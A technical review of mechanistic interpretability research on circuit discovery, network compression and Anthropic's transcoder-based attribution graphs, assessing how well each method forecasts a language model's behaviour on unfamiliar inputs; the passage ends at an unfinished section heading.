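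Scores for individual sentences vary widely, and a few reach tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, regard this variation as largely harmless. Extreme scores tend to occur where the model's own effect is small, because dividing by a small number gives a large ratio even if the circuit is only slightly off. This reasonably defends the circuit as an account of the average, but the average is still a poor forecast for any one sentence. The average can also hide a failure to predict the model's errors, because the model makes so few. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 640 of 60,000 prompts, so a program that always gave the right name would agree with it 98.9 per cent of the time.

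Miller and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to run the test, because the ablation method partly defines the task. Replacing a head's output with its average across the sentences preserves whatever they have in common, including the fact that a name should come next. Setting the output to zero destroys this information, so the circuit must also include the components that provide it to pass the test.

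In one example, a tiny transformer's weights are compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so swapping in the connection's value from another input changes nothing. Setting that value to zero, however, breaks the program. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether we count working out the positions as part of the task.

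The choice of contrasting prompts also affects which circuit is found. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) changes only the second mention of the subject and keeps the other names, which removes less information than replacing all three. *Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a single answer, as attribution graphs do using a replacement model. On multiple-choice questions, its contrasting prompts reveal connections between the question and the options, while a different kind of contrast would mainly reveal connections that match option labels.

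### Many circuits in one small network

A network can contain many circuits that each produce the same behaviour, although researchers often write as if there were only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (exclusive or), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly.

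Next they tried to interpret each of these circuits as a series of logic gates. One can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". For each neuron, they looked for gates that were consistent with its activity. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for neurons that acted as each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

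The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ from these toy networks. But when they trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

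The paper notes that having many valid descriptions needn't matter if we only want predictions. All 85 circuits give the same answers on the four possible pairs of inputs, so any of them can be used to predict the output. But a language task has inputs that nobody has tried, and two circuits that agree on every tested prompt could disagree on a new one, as the counting and nesting rules for brackets do.

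A search can also find an entirely different circuit when some examples are replaced with equivalent ones, according to *Certified Circuits* (2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates two sources of instability, the noise from a limited sample of prompts and researchers' choices of contrasting prompts and settings. More prompts should reduce the noise, and a better search method can also help, as Wu and colleagues showed with one of their own. Researchers would still have to choose which contrast to use.

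Some researchers have responded with formal guarantees. *Certified Circuits* keeps only components that provably stay in the circuit after a limited number of edits to the examples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit whose output provably stays within a set tolerance of the network's for all inputs within a certain distance of the tested ones. Rewording a prompt could easily exceed these limits, and the guarantees would then no longer apply.

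### The same task in different words

To test the effect of wording, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for a task, written in different templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. One of the tasks was subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". In GPT-2 small, the templates for this task fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between the groups.

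Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect object task and in a second small model, Pythia-160M. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) similarly found that indirect object circuits cluster by prompt format, even though it traced only prompts that the model completed correctly. People can phrase a task in endless ways, so Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a circuit for a whole task or reliably predict how intervening on a circuit will work in an untried template. They had hoped that training a model to use fewer connections would make it rely on a single circuit, but found no strong evidence that this solves the problem.

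*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, also for agreement. The test used pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and measured how far the model's preferred verb form changed when the circuit's activity was transplanted from one sentence to the other. Transplants between sentence templates generally worked about as well as transplants within one, except that activity from the simplest template didn't work in the others, although theirs worked in it. The circuit also worked with new words. Intervening on it moved the model's preference 82 per cent of the way to its natural value with unfamiliar subjects, and 85 per cent with unfamiliar verbs.

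These findings may be compatible, because Wu and colleagues compared lists of connections, while the transplant test checked whether activity in a fixed set of components has the same effect elsewhere. Two lists can differ a lot and still share the components that matter most. The altered indirect object sentences are a milder example, since the heads stayed the same while the connections changed. Still, researchers learned only by experiment that the simplest template was an exception.

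### Limiting the claim to the original prompts

A defender of circuits could object that most of these experiments test a claim that nobody made. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness only on sentences from their own 15 templates, and Nainani and colleagues accept that there was no prior reason to expect the circuit to generalise. Miller and colleagues' work also supports this objection. If the prompts and the ablation method together define the task, a sentence with two repeated names belongs to a different task.

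This is a fair reading of the original experiments, but it makes the circuit little use for predicting the model's outputs. Within the 15 templates, we can use the circuit to predict that the model will usually prefer the unrepeated name, even with new names, places and objects. We could learn the same thing more directly by running the model on a sample of such sentences.

The circuit is more informative about interventions. For example, it implies that disrupting the S-inhibition heads will shift the name movers' attention back towards "John", as happened when Wang and colleagues patched those heads. It can also suggest where the model might fail, as it did with the repeated names, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of that test without a circuit.

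The restriction is also hard to apply. People would see all the agreement templates as versions of one task, yet GPT-2 small used almost entirely different connections for two groups of them. We would have to test a new template to know whether a circuit covers it. Readers are also likely to apply the rule "remove every name that occurs more than once" to any sentence with names, because its wording isn't limited to particular templates.

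### Predicting success from shared circuits

Researchers can measure how far a circuit carries over to other prompts and use the result to predict performance. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divides a task into subtasks and, for each subtask, ranks the model's connections by how much ablating each one changes performance. A model has a stable circuit if these rankings are similar, on average, across subtasks.

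In one experiment, Google's Gemma-2-2b added two numbers of one to eight digits each, with a separate subtask for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. Grouping subtasks whose rankings correlate at 0.6 or more gives about five families. Sums with a longer first number were in a different family from sums with a longer second number. Order makes no difference in addition, so a model that had mastered it shouldn't process the two so differently. Reversing the lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 per cent.

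But a stable circuit isn't always desirable. Sun also tested Microsoft's Phi-1.5 on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding brackets can't change the answer, but the model used a different circuit when they were present, and its performance fell by 40 per cent. In expressions with both "not" and "and", brackets can change the answer. The model again used different circuits, this time appropriately, and its performance held up. To interpret a stability score, we therefore need to know which inputs should share a circuit.

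The addition results also depend on the threshold, since all the subtasks form a single family at 0.4. More importantly, Sun measured accuracy on the same subtasks used to find the circuits. The experiment shows that differences in circuits go along with differences in accuracy, but Sun didn't use short sums to predict accuracy on longer ones.

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4 per cent for digits, 36.4 for English, 17.9 for Spanish and 6.8 for Italian. They made contrasting prompts by swapping plus and minus signs, so that "44 + 22" became "44 − 22". They then used gradients to estimate how much each feed-forward unit contributed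 to the difference in the model's answers, and took the top 1 per cent of units as the circuit.

The average overlap with the circuit for digits was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, and accuracy fell in the same order. An overlap of 0.145 means two circuits of equal size share about a quarter of their units. Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the result for Italian wasn't statistically significant. There were only 13 models, of very different sizes, so these correlations could partly reflect the models' general quality.

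Comparing problems within a single model avoids this difficulty. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied significantly more on their digit circuit for problems they solved than for problems they got wrong, with a median correlation of 0.38. A model's answer was almost always wrong when it hardly used the circuit, and more likely to be right, though still sometimes wrong, when it did. De Varda and colleagues conclude that they can predict failure more confidently than success.

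They also compared the method with simpler signals in Llama-3.1-8B. In English, use of the circuit accounted for 11.0 per cent of the variation in correctness, and the model's uncertainty about its next token accounted for 11.9 per cent. In Spanish, circuit use accounted for only 5.3 per cent and uncertainty for 20.4 per cent. Each signal added information that the other lacked, and both can be computed without the correct answers. But both require running the model on the problem, so they can flag a doubtful answer but can't forecast how the model will do in an untried format.

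## When does a compressed copy stop matching the original network?

Researchers can keep every component of a network and simplify what happens inside it, instead of isolating a circuit. This compressed copy is easier to inspect because it uses fewer numbers, but we can learn about the original from it only as long as the two match.

### Three ways to compress a network

Friedman and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2024, compared three methods of simplifying attention heads. The first is singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions in a set of vectors. They collected the queries and keys that a head produced on 1,000 training strings, found the directions that account for most of their size, and discarded the part of each vector that lies outside the top few. (Principal component analysis, or PCA, is nearly the same method but subtracts the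 average vector first.)

Clustering sorts the vectors into groups and replaces each vector with the centre of its group. With 16 groups of keys, a head can distinguish only 16 kinds of token, so a researcher can examine each kind individually.

Single-token attention keeps the queries and keys unchanged but replaces softmax with the hard attention that Hahn analysed, so each head attends only to the highest-scoring token. It needs no data, whereas SVD directions and cluster centres are computed from a particular sample of inputs and could differ for another sample.

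### Keeping 99.99 per cent of the variance

A network with two inputs shows why the sample matters. Suppose it outputs the sign of x1 + 5·x2. In training, x1 is always 1 or −1 and x2 is always 0.01 or −0.01, with all four combinations equally common, so the sum always has the same sign as x1. The variance of x1 is 1 and that of x2 is 0.0001, so a copy that drops x2 keeps 99.99 per cent of the variance and matches the network's output on every training input. But on the input (1, −1), the network's sum is −4 and the copy's is +1.

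Clustering has the same problem, even with a separate centre for each of the four training inputs. The nearest centre to (1, −1) is (1, −0.01), which gives a sum of 0.95.

Dropping x2 changes the sum by 5·x2, so the copy's sign differs from the network's only if x2 has the opposite sign to x1 and is more than a fifth of x1's size. For that to happen, x2 would have to be more than 20 times as large as in training. We can't calculate this limit from the variance alone, because the factor of 5 comes from the network's weights.

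We can also use the weights to make a better copy. If we keep only the direction (1, 5), we lose most of the variance but none of the information that the network uses.

| Copy | Training variance kept | Training answers | Sum on (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop x2 | 99.99% | all correct | +1 |
| Four cluster centres | 100% | all correct | +0.95 |
| Keep only the direction (1, 5) | 3.9% | all correct | −4, as in the original |

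Real networks apply many further operations to each vector, so one can rarely find a single direction that is sufficient for every input.

### Unfamiliar bracket structures

Friedman and colleagues tested whether this happens in trained transformers. They used strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and trained two-layer networks with one head per layer on 200,000 of them. The networks had to predict the next token. The researchers scored them on closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening bracket, using several test sets of 20,000 strings:

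- **Seen structures** have a pattern of opening and closing brackets that occurred in training, but with different types of bracket. For example, `([])` and `{()}` have the same structure.
- **Unseen structures** have a new pattern but no new depths. The researchers tested strings of up to 32 tokens separately from longer ones.
- **Unseen depths** come from strings nested at least 10 deep and at most 20.

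The original networks were perfect on seen structures, almost perfect on unseen ones and about 75 per cent accurate on the depth test. Their method seemed to resemble an algorithm that other researchers had written by hand. The first head attends broadly to the string, so the network can work out the nesting depth at each position. The second head uses this depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

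The researchers compressed only the second head. With four of the head's 32 dimensions left, the copy's predictions nearly matched the original's on seen structures but differed considerably on unseen ones. Clustering produced a similar gap. Anyone who relied on these copies would have underestimated the network's performance on unseen structures.

When the copies made errors on the shorter unseen structures, they tended to attend to a bracket an even number of positions away from the correct one. A matching pair always encloses an even number of brackets, and one of the strongest directions in the queries and keys separated odd depths from even ones. The errors suggest that compression kept this distinction but removed some of the information about exact depth.

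Strings with familiar structures apparently don't require much precision. On the depth test, a copy with eight dimensions made many of the same mistakes as the original at shallow depths, where both confused depths that were two apart. But the copy did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original handled well.

Some changes of input cause no such gap. The researchers also tested networks that translate commands such as "turn thrice" into "TURN TURN TURN". The compressed copies matched the originals equally well on new combinations with the verb "jump", which the original training data contained only as an isolated word. There was a small but consistent gap on longer sequences.

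### Single-token attention on deeper nesting

Copies with single-token attention matched the original networks on both seen and unseen structures. They diverged on the depth test, where they were slightly more accurate than the originals, so anyone relying on them would have overestimated the networks.

The original sometimes gave the most attention to the correct bracket and still made the wrong prediction, because the other brackets together received too much. For example, if the correct bracket is a `[` with 40 per cent of the attention and two `(` brackets have 30 per cent each, the weighted sum favours `(` by 60 to 40. A single-token copy reads only the token with the most attention, so it correctly predicts `[`. The copy fails where the original succeeds if a `(` has 40 per cent, and the correct `[` and another `[` have 30 per cent each.

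Later work on attention helps explain both cases. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, trained a one-head network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent on sets of 16, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384. The head's attention spread out as the sets grew, as the softmax limit in Hahn's argument implies. Single-token attention would prevent this spreading, but the wrong item is more likely to get the highest score in a larger set. The researchers therefore warn that switching a trained network to single-token attention can lower its accuracy.

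They instead sharpened the attention by an amount that depended on how spread out it was. This raised accuracy to 57.7 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 14.0 per cent on the largest sets, so most of the loss remained. The same correction worked poorly when they applied it to Google's Gemma 2B after training, on tasks such as sorting. Numbers in these tasks often span several tokens, so a head that reads only one token misses part of the number. Single-token attention can therefore describe a bracket-matching head well but not a head that reads numbers.

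### Copying names in computer code

In their other main experiment, Friedman and colleagues used a more practical task: predicting the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They trained networks with four layers and four heads per layer, then compressed one head at a time with SVD. They counted how often the prediction stayed the same, considering only characters that the original network had predicted correctly.

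Compression changed predictions more often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on new Java functions. The difference was statistically significant at every level of compression, though the test compared only three training runs. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, unlike in random bracket strings, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next.

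The gap also depended on what the network had to predict. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and Java keywords. Friedman and colleagues think that compression most harms "algorithmic" predictions, where the network has to use one particular feature precisely. For instance, to repeat a variable's name, the network has to find the earlier occurrence and copy the character that came next. If it attends to a slightly different place, it copies a different character. The network can use several nearby clues to predict a keyword, so distorting one head matters less.

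The results for one head support this explanation. It appeared to be an induction head, like those in the indirect object circuit. When the researchers reduced its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16, predictions of repeated names stayed the same only 75 per cent of the time in Java and as little as 61 per cent in other languages. The bracket copies are more worrying because they looked almost perfect on familiar structures, whereas a researcher would already have noticed the problem with this head in Java.

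All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps between the copy and the original network.

### Features with little variance

The paper offers two possible explanations for the gaps. The sample used to fit the copy may not contain the relevant inputs, as with depths above 10. Or the sample may contain them, but the feature that matters may account for so little of the variance that compression removes it.

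*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an example of the second problem. A network learned to output two independent properties of its input, one easy to compute and the other hard, and it got both right on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 per cent, although the network used them in the same way. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property but barely showed the hard one.

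The difference arises partly because networks usually learn easy features first, and training on the hard property first narrowed it. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and image networks. Their results show that a feature's share of the variance can be a poor guide to its importance, though they aren't fully independent confirmation because Lampinen also worked on the 2024 paper.

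Directions with little variance can be especially useful for recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) tried to do this by measuring how far the inputs' internal vectors lay from those of familiar ones. The 96 directions in which familiar inputs varied least gave a score of 81.81, against 68.32 for the 96 in which they varied most, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. SVD would discard the more useful set. This suggests that a compressed copy may be unreliable when an unusually large part of a new input's vector lies in the discarded directions, although the result doesn't show that the network's answers depend on them.

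In the extreme case, compression removes all the relevant information. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) proves that PCA can keep more than 99.9999 per cent of the variance while erasing every sign of a rare event. Even the best possible classifier would then give the same answer for every case. The proof concerns data compressed before classification, but the same mathematics applies to vectors inside a network.

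### Choosing a simplification for new inputs

Tembine's remedy is to give more weight to rare and damaging events when choosing which directions to keep, and a test on credit card fraud supports it. But the method needs examples of those events, so it can't help with a change that nobody anticipated.

Choosing directions by their effect on the output can also fail if we measure that effect only on familiar inputs. In the two-input example, dropping x2 changes the sum by just 0.05 in training and never changes the answer. We would need to measure the effect on a wider range of inputs.

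*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) did this for input length. The researchers trained small transformers on strings of fewer than 50 tokens and simplified them using strings of up to 150. Their method first rewrites a network as a program in a language similar to RASP. The translation is exact if a linear operation can replace each layer normalisation step, but the program is usually very long. The method then removes lines that have little effect on the network's predictions. For one network that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced 16,201,616 lines to three, which count how often each character appears and pick the most common one.

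Huang and colleagues counted a simplification as successful if the program's predictions matched the network's on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 formal languages where a network had generalised to longer strings. They failed on the six tasks and languages where no network had generalised.

One of the successes was a network for brackets of a single type, nested up to four deep. Its program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far and allows another opening bracket only if the difference is less than four. The method failed for a maximum depth of three because the linear replacement for layer normalisation didn't work.

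The researchers also fitted programs only to strings of the lengths used in training. This let them simplify some networks that hadn't generalised, but the programs didn't match those networks on longer strings. So the problem that Friedman and colleagues found with SVD and clustering also affects a method that selects parts by their effect on predictions.

Using longer strings is therefore a limited improvement. Huang and colleagues checked the programs on new strings from the same range of lengths used to fit them. The programs still match the network on strings longer than its training data, but they weren't tested on strings beyond that range. Fitting them also requires running the network on the longer strings, and those runs would be enough to measure its accuracy at those lengths. The program adds a readable rule, which one could use to predict the network's behavior on still longer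 inputs and then test those predictions. The method has so far worked only on small networks trained on a single task.

Another option is to build the simplification into the network before training. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses an alternative to softmax that can give some tokens exactly zero attention. A head can then keep its attention on the same few tokens however long the text is, and a description can leave out the tokens with zero attention without losing anything. This approach doesn't help with networks that already use softmax, and Veličković and colleagues note that training large transformers with strict single-token attention tends to work badly.

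For existing networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes looking for a theoretical limit on how much a copy's internal computation can differ from the original's, given how well the copy reconstructs the original's internal vectors. Such a limit would need more information than how well the copy reconstructs those vectors on familiar inputs. In the two-input example, we could replace the factor of 5 with any number from −99 to 99 without changing any training answer or the 99.99 per cent of variance that the copy keeps.

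## Can a readable replacement for a large language model forecast what the model will do?

A person can still examine a two-layer bracket network after compressing one of its heads, but a commercial language model has far more components, and the individual neurons in its feed-forward blocks often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic tried to get around this by training a second network to imitate the feed-forward blocks using parts that people can label. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

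### Building the replacement

Researchers call the imitating network a transcoder. At each layer, it takes the residual stream vector x and calculates a long list of numbers:

a = JumpReLU(W·x)

Here W is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero. Each position in the list is a feature, and a feature is active if its number isn't zero. The transcoder multiplies each active feature's learned vector by the feature's number and adds up the results to predict the feed-forward block's output. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs, while a penalty keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, but on average only 235 are active at a given token. Researchers can therefore look at the texts where a feature is active and give it a label, such as "the word 'digital'".

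In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and all later ones. One feature can therefore perform a computation that the original model spreads over several layers. This makes the computation easier to follow, but the replacement may reach the same output by different steps. When Ameisen and colleagues trained a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other from layer to layer. This interaction disappeared in the cross-layer version.

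The replacement model consists of the transcoder and the original attention heads. It can run on any text, so it could in principle forecast the original model's output. The largest replacement for the research model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. To avoid easy cases, the researchers used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate on ordinary text may be higher. The test also excluded every prompt the original got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the replacement would make the same mistakes.

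Long answers would be hard to forecast even with a much better match. If a replacement matched the original on 95 per cent of tokens, and its mismatches were independent, it would reproduce an entire 50-token answer only about 8 per cent of the time.

### Exact on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which has the same internal vectors and logits as the original model on that prompt. They run the original on the prompt, record the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's prediction, and add these differences to the replacement as fixed error terms. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors from layer normalisation at their values from that run.

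Because so much is frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the less influential parts and group similar features by hand. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the simplified graph for Haiku has arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas", from "Texas" to "say Austin", and directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

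The exact match doesn't help us predict what the model will do on another prompt. Suppose a block squares its input, and the transcoder has learned to multiply by three instead. If the input is 2, the block outputs 4 and the transcoder outputs 6, so an error term of −2 corrects the output to 4. If the input is 5, the block outputs 25, but the transcoder with its old error term outputs 13. A new error term of 10 would correct this, but we would have to run the original block to calculate it. Error terms would give an exact match on any one prompt even if the transcoder always output zero.

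A local replacement model can still be informative about the prompt it was built for. Lindsey and colleagues estimate, from their own judgement rather than a formal test, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published examples are success cases. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues have since replicated and extended the method in a collaboration between Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations.

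### Planning a rhyme

One of the success cases concerns how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. These features also influenced words before the rhyme, such as "like" in "like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line.

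If these features determine the rhyme, changing them at the line break should change how the line ends. The researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the last word, but only when they intervened at the line break. They then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. It often rewrote the rest of the line to fit.

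The timing mattered, which is good evidence of planning, because a feature that simply made the model more likely to output "green" should also have worked later in the line. But the researchers predicted only the effect of changing the model's internal state, and didn't use the graph to predict how Haiku would finish a new couplet. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the other half, or the model may not always plan.

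The Dallas example supports the same kind of prediction. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Predictions about interventions are less reliable when they need to be precise. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one path puts the sum near 92 and another computes its last digit, 5. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should make the model add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

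Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the research model. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. This is partly due to the test's design, because freezing attention patterns makes a feature's direct effect on the next one almost certain to match the graph. Only indirect effects really test the graph. When they made the same change in the local replacement and in the original model, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

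### From one prompt to others

Some features do have the same role in other texts. One feature in the graph for 36 + 59 handles sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues also found it active in tables of astronomical measurements and lists of academic references. In one reference, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

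This is better evidence for generalisation than another addition problem, since the text contains no plus sign and never states the number 1959. But the researchers found the example by searching for texts where the feature was active. They couldn't have worked out from the graph alone that the model would use the feature for journal references.

Other features are much more specific than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues compared three prompts for the opposite of "small", written in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. So even when two prompts have the same meaning, a graph made for one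 may omit features that matter for the other.

### A forecast about line breaks

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used what they had learned about one of Haiku's mechanisms to construct inputs that would mislead the model. They studied text with a fixed maximum line width, where the model has to predict when a new line starts. This is difficult because the model receives tokens without their character counts.

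In their main example, the maximum width is 50 characters, and the last line so far is 42 characters long. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space before it and the full stop after it. It doesn't fit, so the model should predict a line break. The researchers found that Haiku does this in four stages:

1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate how many characters the line contains so far. Roughly speaking, they multiply the number of tokens by an average length of four characters and then correct for unusually long or short tokens.
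2. At each line break, other features record the width of the line that has just ended.
3. "Boundary heads" compare the two numbers. They attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is almost as long as the last one. Several of these heads respond at different distances from the limit, so together they give a precise estimate of the space left.
4. Late in the network, the model compares this estimate with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a line break if the word is too long.

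Haiku stores the character count as a position along a curve in its residual stream. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variance in the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150. Replacing the vector for the true count with the average vector for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The researchers then examined the counting heads in a wider range of texts. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one sometimes attended to the characters "@@" instead. Software tools use these characters to mark sections in lists of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting from the marker. If the heads also attended to "@@" in ordinary prose, inserting it should disrupt the model's estimate of the line's length.

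As predicted, when Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminium example, keeping the line the same length, the heads attended to it and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. To check whether any meaningless insertion would have the same effect, they tried 180 other pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few had a large effect. Most of these looked like code or separators, and the counting heads tended to attend to them too.

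The "@@" result also held in another task, in which the model had to pick the shorter of two lines. Its answers were consistent with measuring a line from the "@@" onwards instead of from the beginning.

Unlike the rhyme experiment, this was a forecast about behaviour on unfamiliar input. It resembles the test in which Wang and colleagues repeated the second name. In both cases, an account of the mechanism suggested where the model would fail but not how often. Gurnee and colleagues had to try other pairs to learn which were disruptive and by how much. The attribution graph contributed indirectly to the forecast. It helped them find the mechanism after an earlier attempt without features had failed, but the weakness was in the attention heads, which the replacement model leaves unchanged.

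Knowing the shape of the curve may not be enough to predict how accurately a model breaks lines. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a model. One trained the model on line breaking, and the other trained its internal character counts to follow an idealised spiral. Over counts from 20 to 300, spiral training fit the intended shape better (an R² of 0.34 against 0.19, where 1 would be perfect), but its line breaks were off by 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 for training on line breaking.

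### Features that change between training runs

The features in a replacement model also depend on how researchers trained it. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this with sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders. Both use a small number of active features, but a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the vector it receives, whereas a transcoder learns to predict a block's output from that vector.

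Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the input and output directions. The pairs shared only 30 per cent of their features for Meta's Llama 3 8B and 42 per cent for the much smaller Pythia-160M. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

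The unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A different seed would have produced a different list of apparently meaningful features. Overlap was lower for larger autoencoders and higher with longer training and some older designs.

The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one of the same size trained on 500 million tokens. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, after training on 5 million tokens, only 2 per cent of features closely matched those from the 500-million-token run. After 50 million, 29 per cent did. Reconstruction quality was already close to that of the full run at both sizes. So two autoencoders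 can preserve a model's predictions about equally well while dividing up its internal activity differently.

If we only run the replacement and read its output, its features don't need to be unique, just as any of the 85 circuits for XOR would give the right answers. But if we use a label such as "planned rhyme" to infer what the model will do in a new situation, the inference may depend on which features one training run happened to produce.

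Ghosh and colleagues review two findings that make the problem look less serious. Autoencoders with different features still tend to cover similar spaces, and the features that vary with the seed contribute little to reconstruction or prediction. These studies are about autoencoders, so they don't show how unstable Anthropic's transcoders are. Some features also seem fairly robust. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count features in dictionaries of different sizes, though some split into more specific versions.

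### Behaviour left in the error terms

Other parts of a model's behaviour may not appear in any feature. The research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In its graph for that prompt, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt's words. The rest came from error terms, which have no labels and no incoming arrows.

The error terms can also leave almost nothing in the graph to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't find out how the model had recognised the request as harmful. They suggest this is unsurprising, because the prompt was very different from the text used to train the transcoder. But a forecast would be most valuable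 for unusual prompts like this one, since developers can easily test a model on ordinary prompts.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. In one example, Haiku correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph shows that the model copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year, which depends on where the heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues say they have found many cases where this omission makes the graphs essentially useless. Forecasting the answer to a new question would require an explanation of what determines where the heads attend, like the one Gurnee and colleagues worked out for line breaks.

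### Training sparse models from the start

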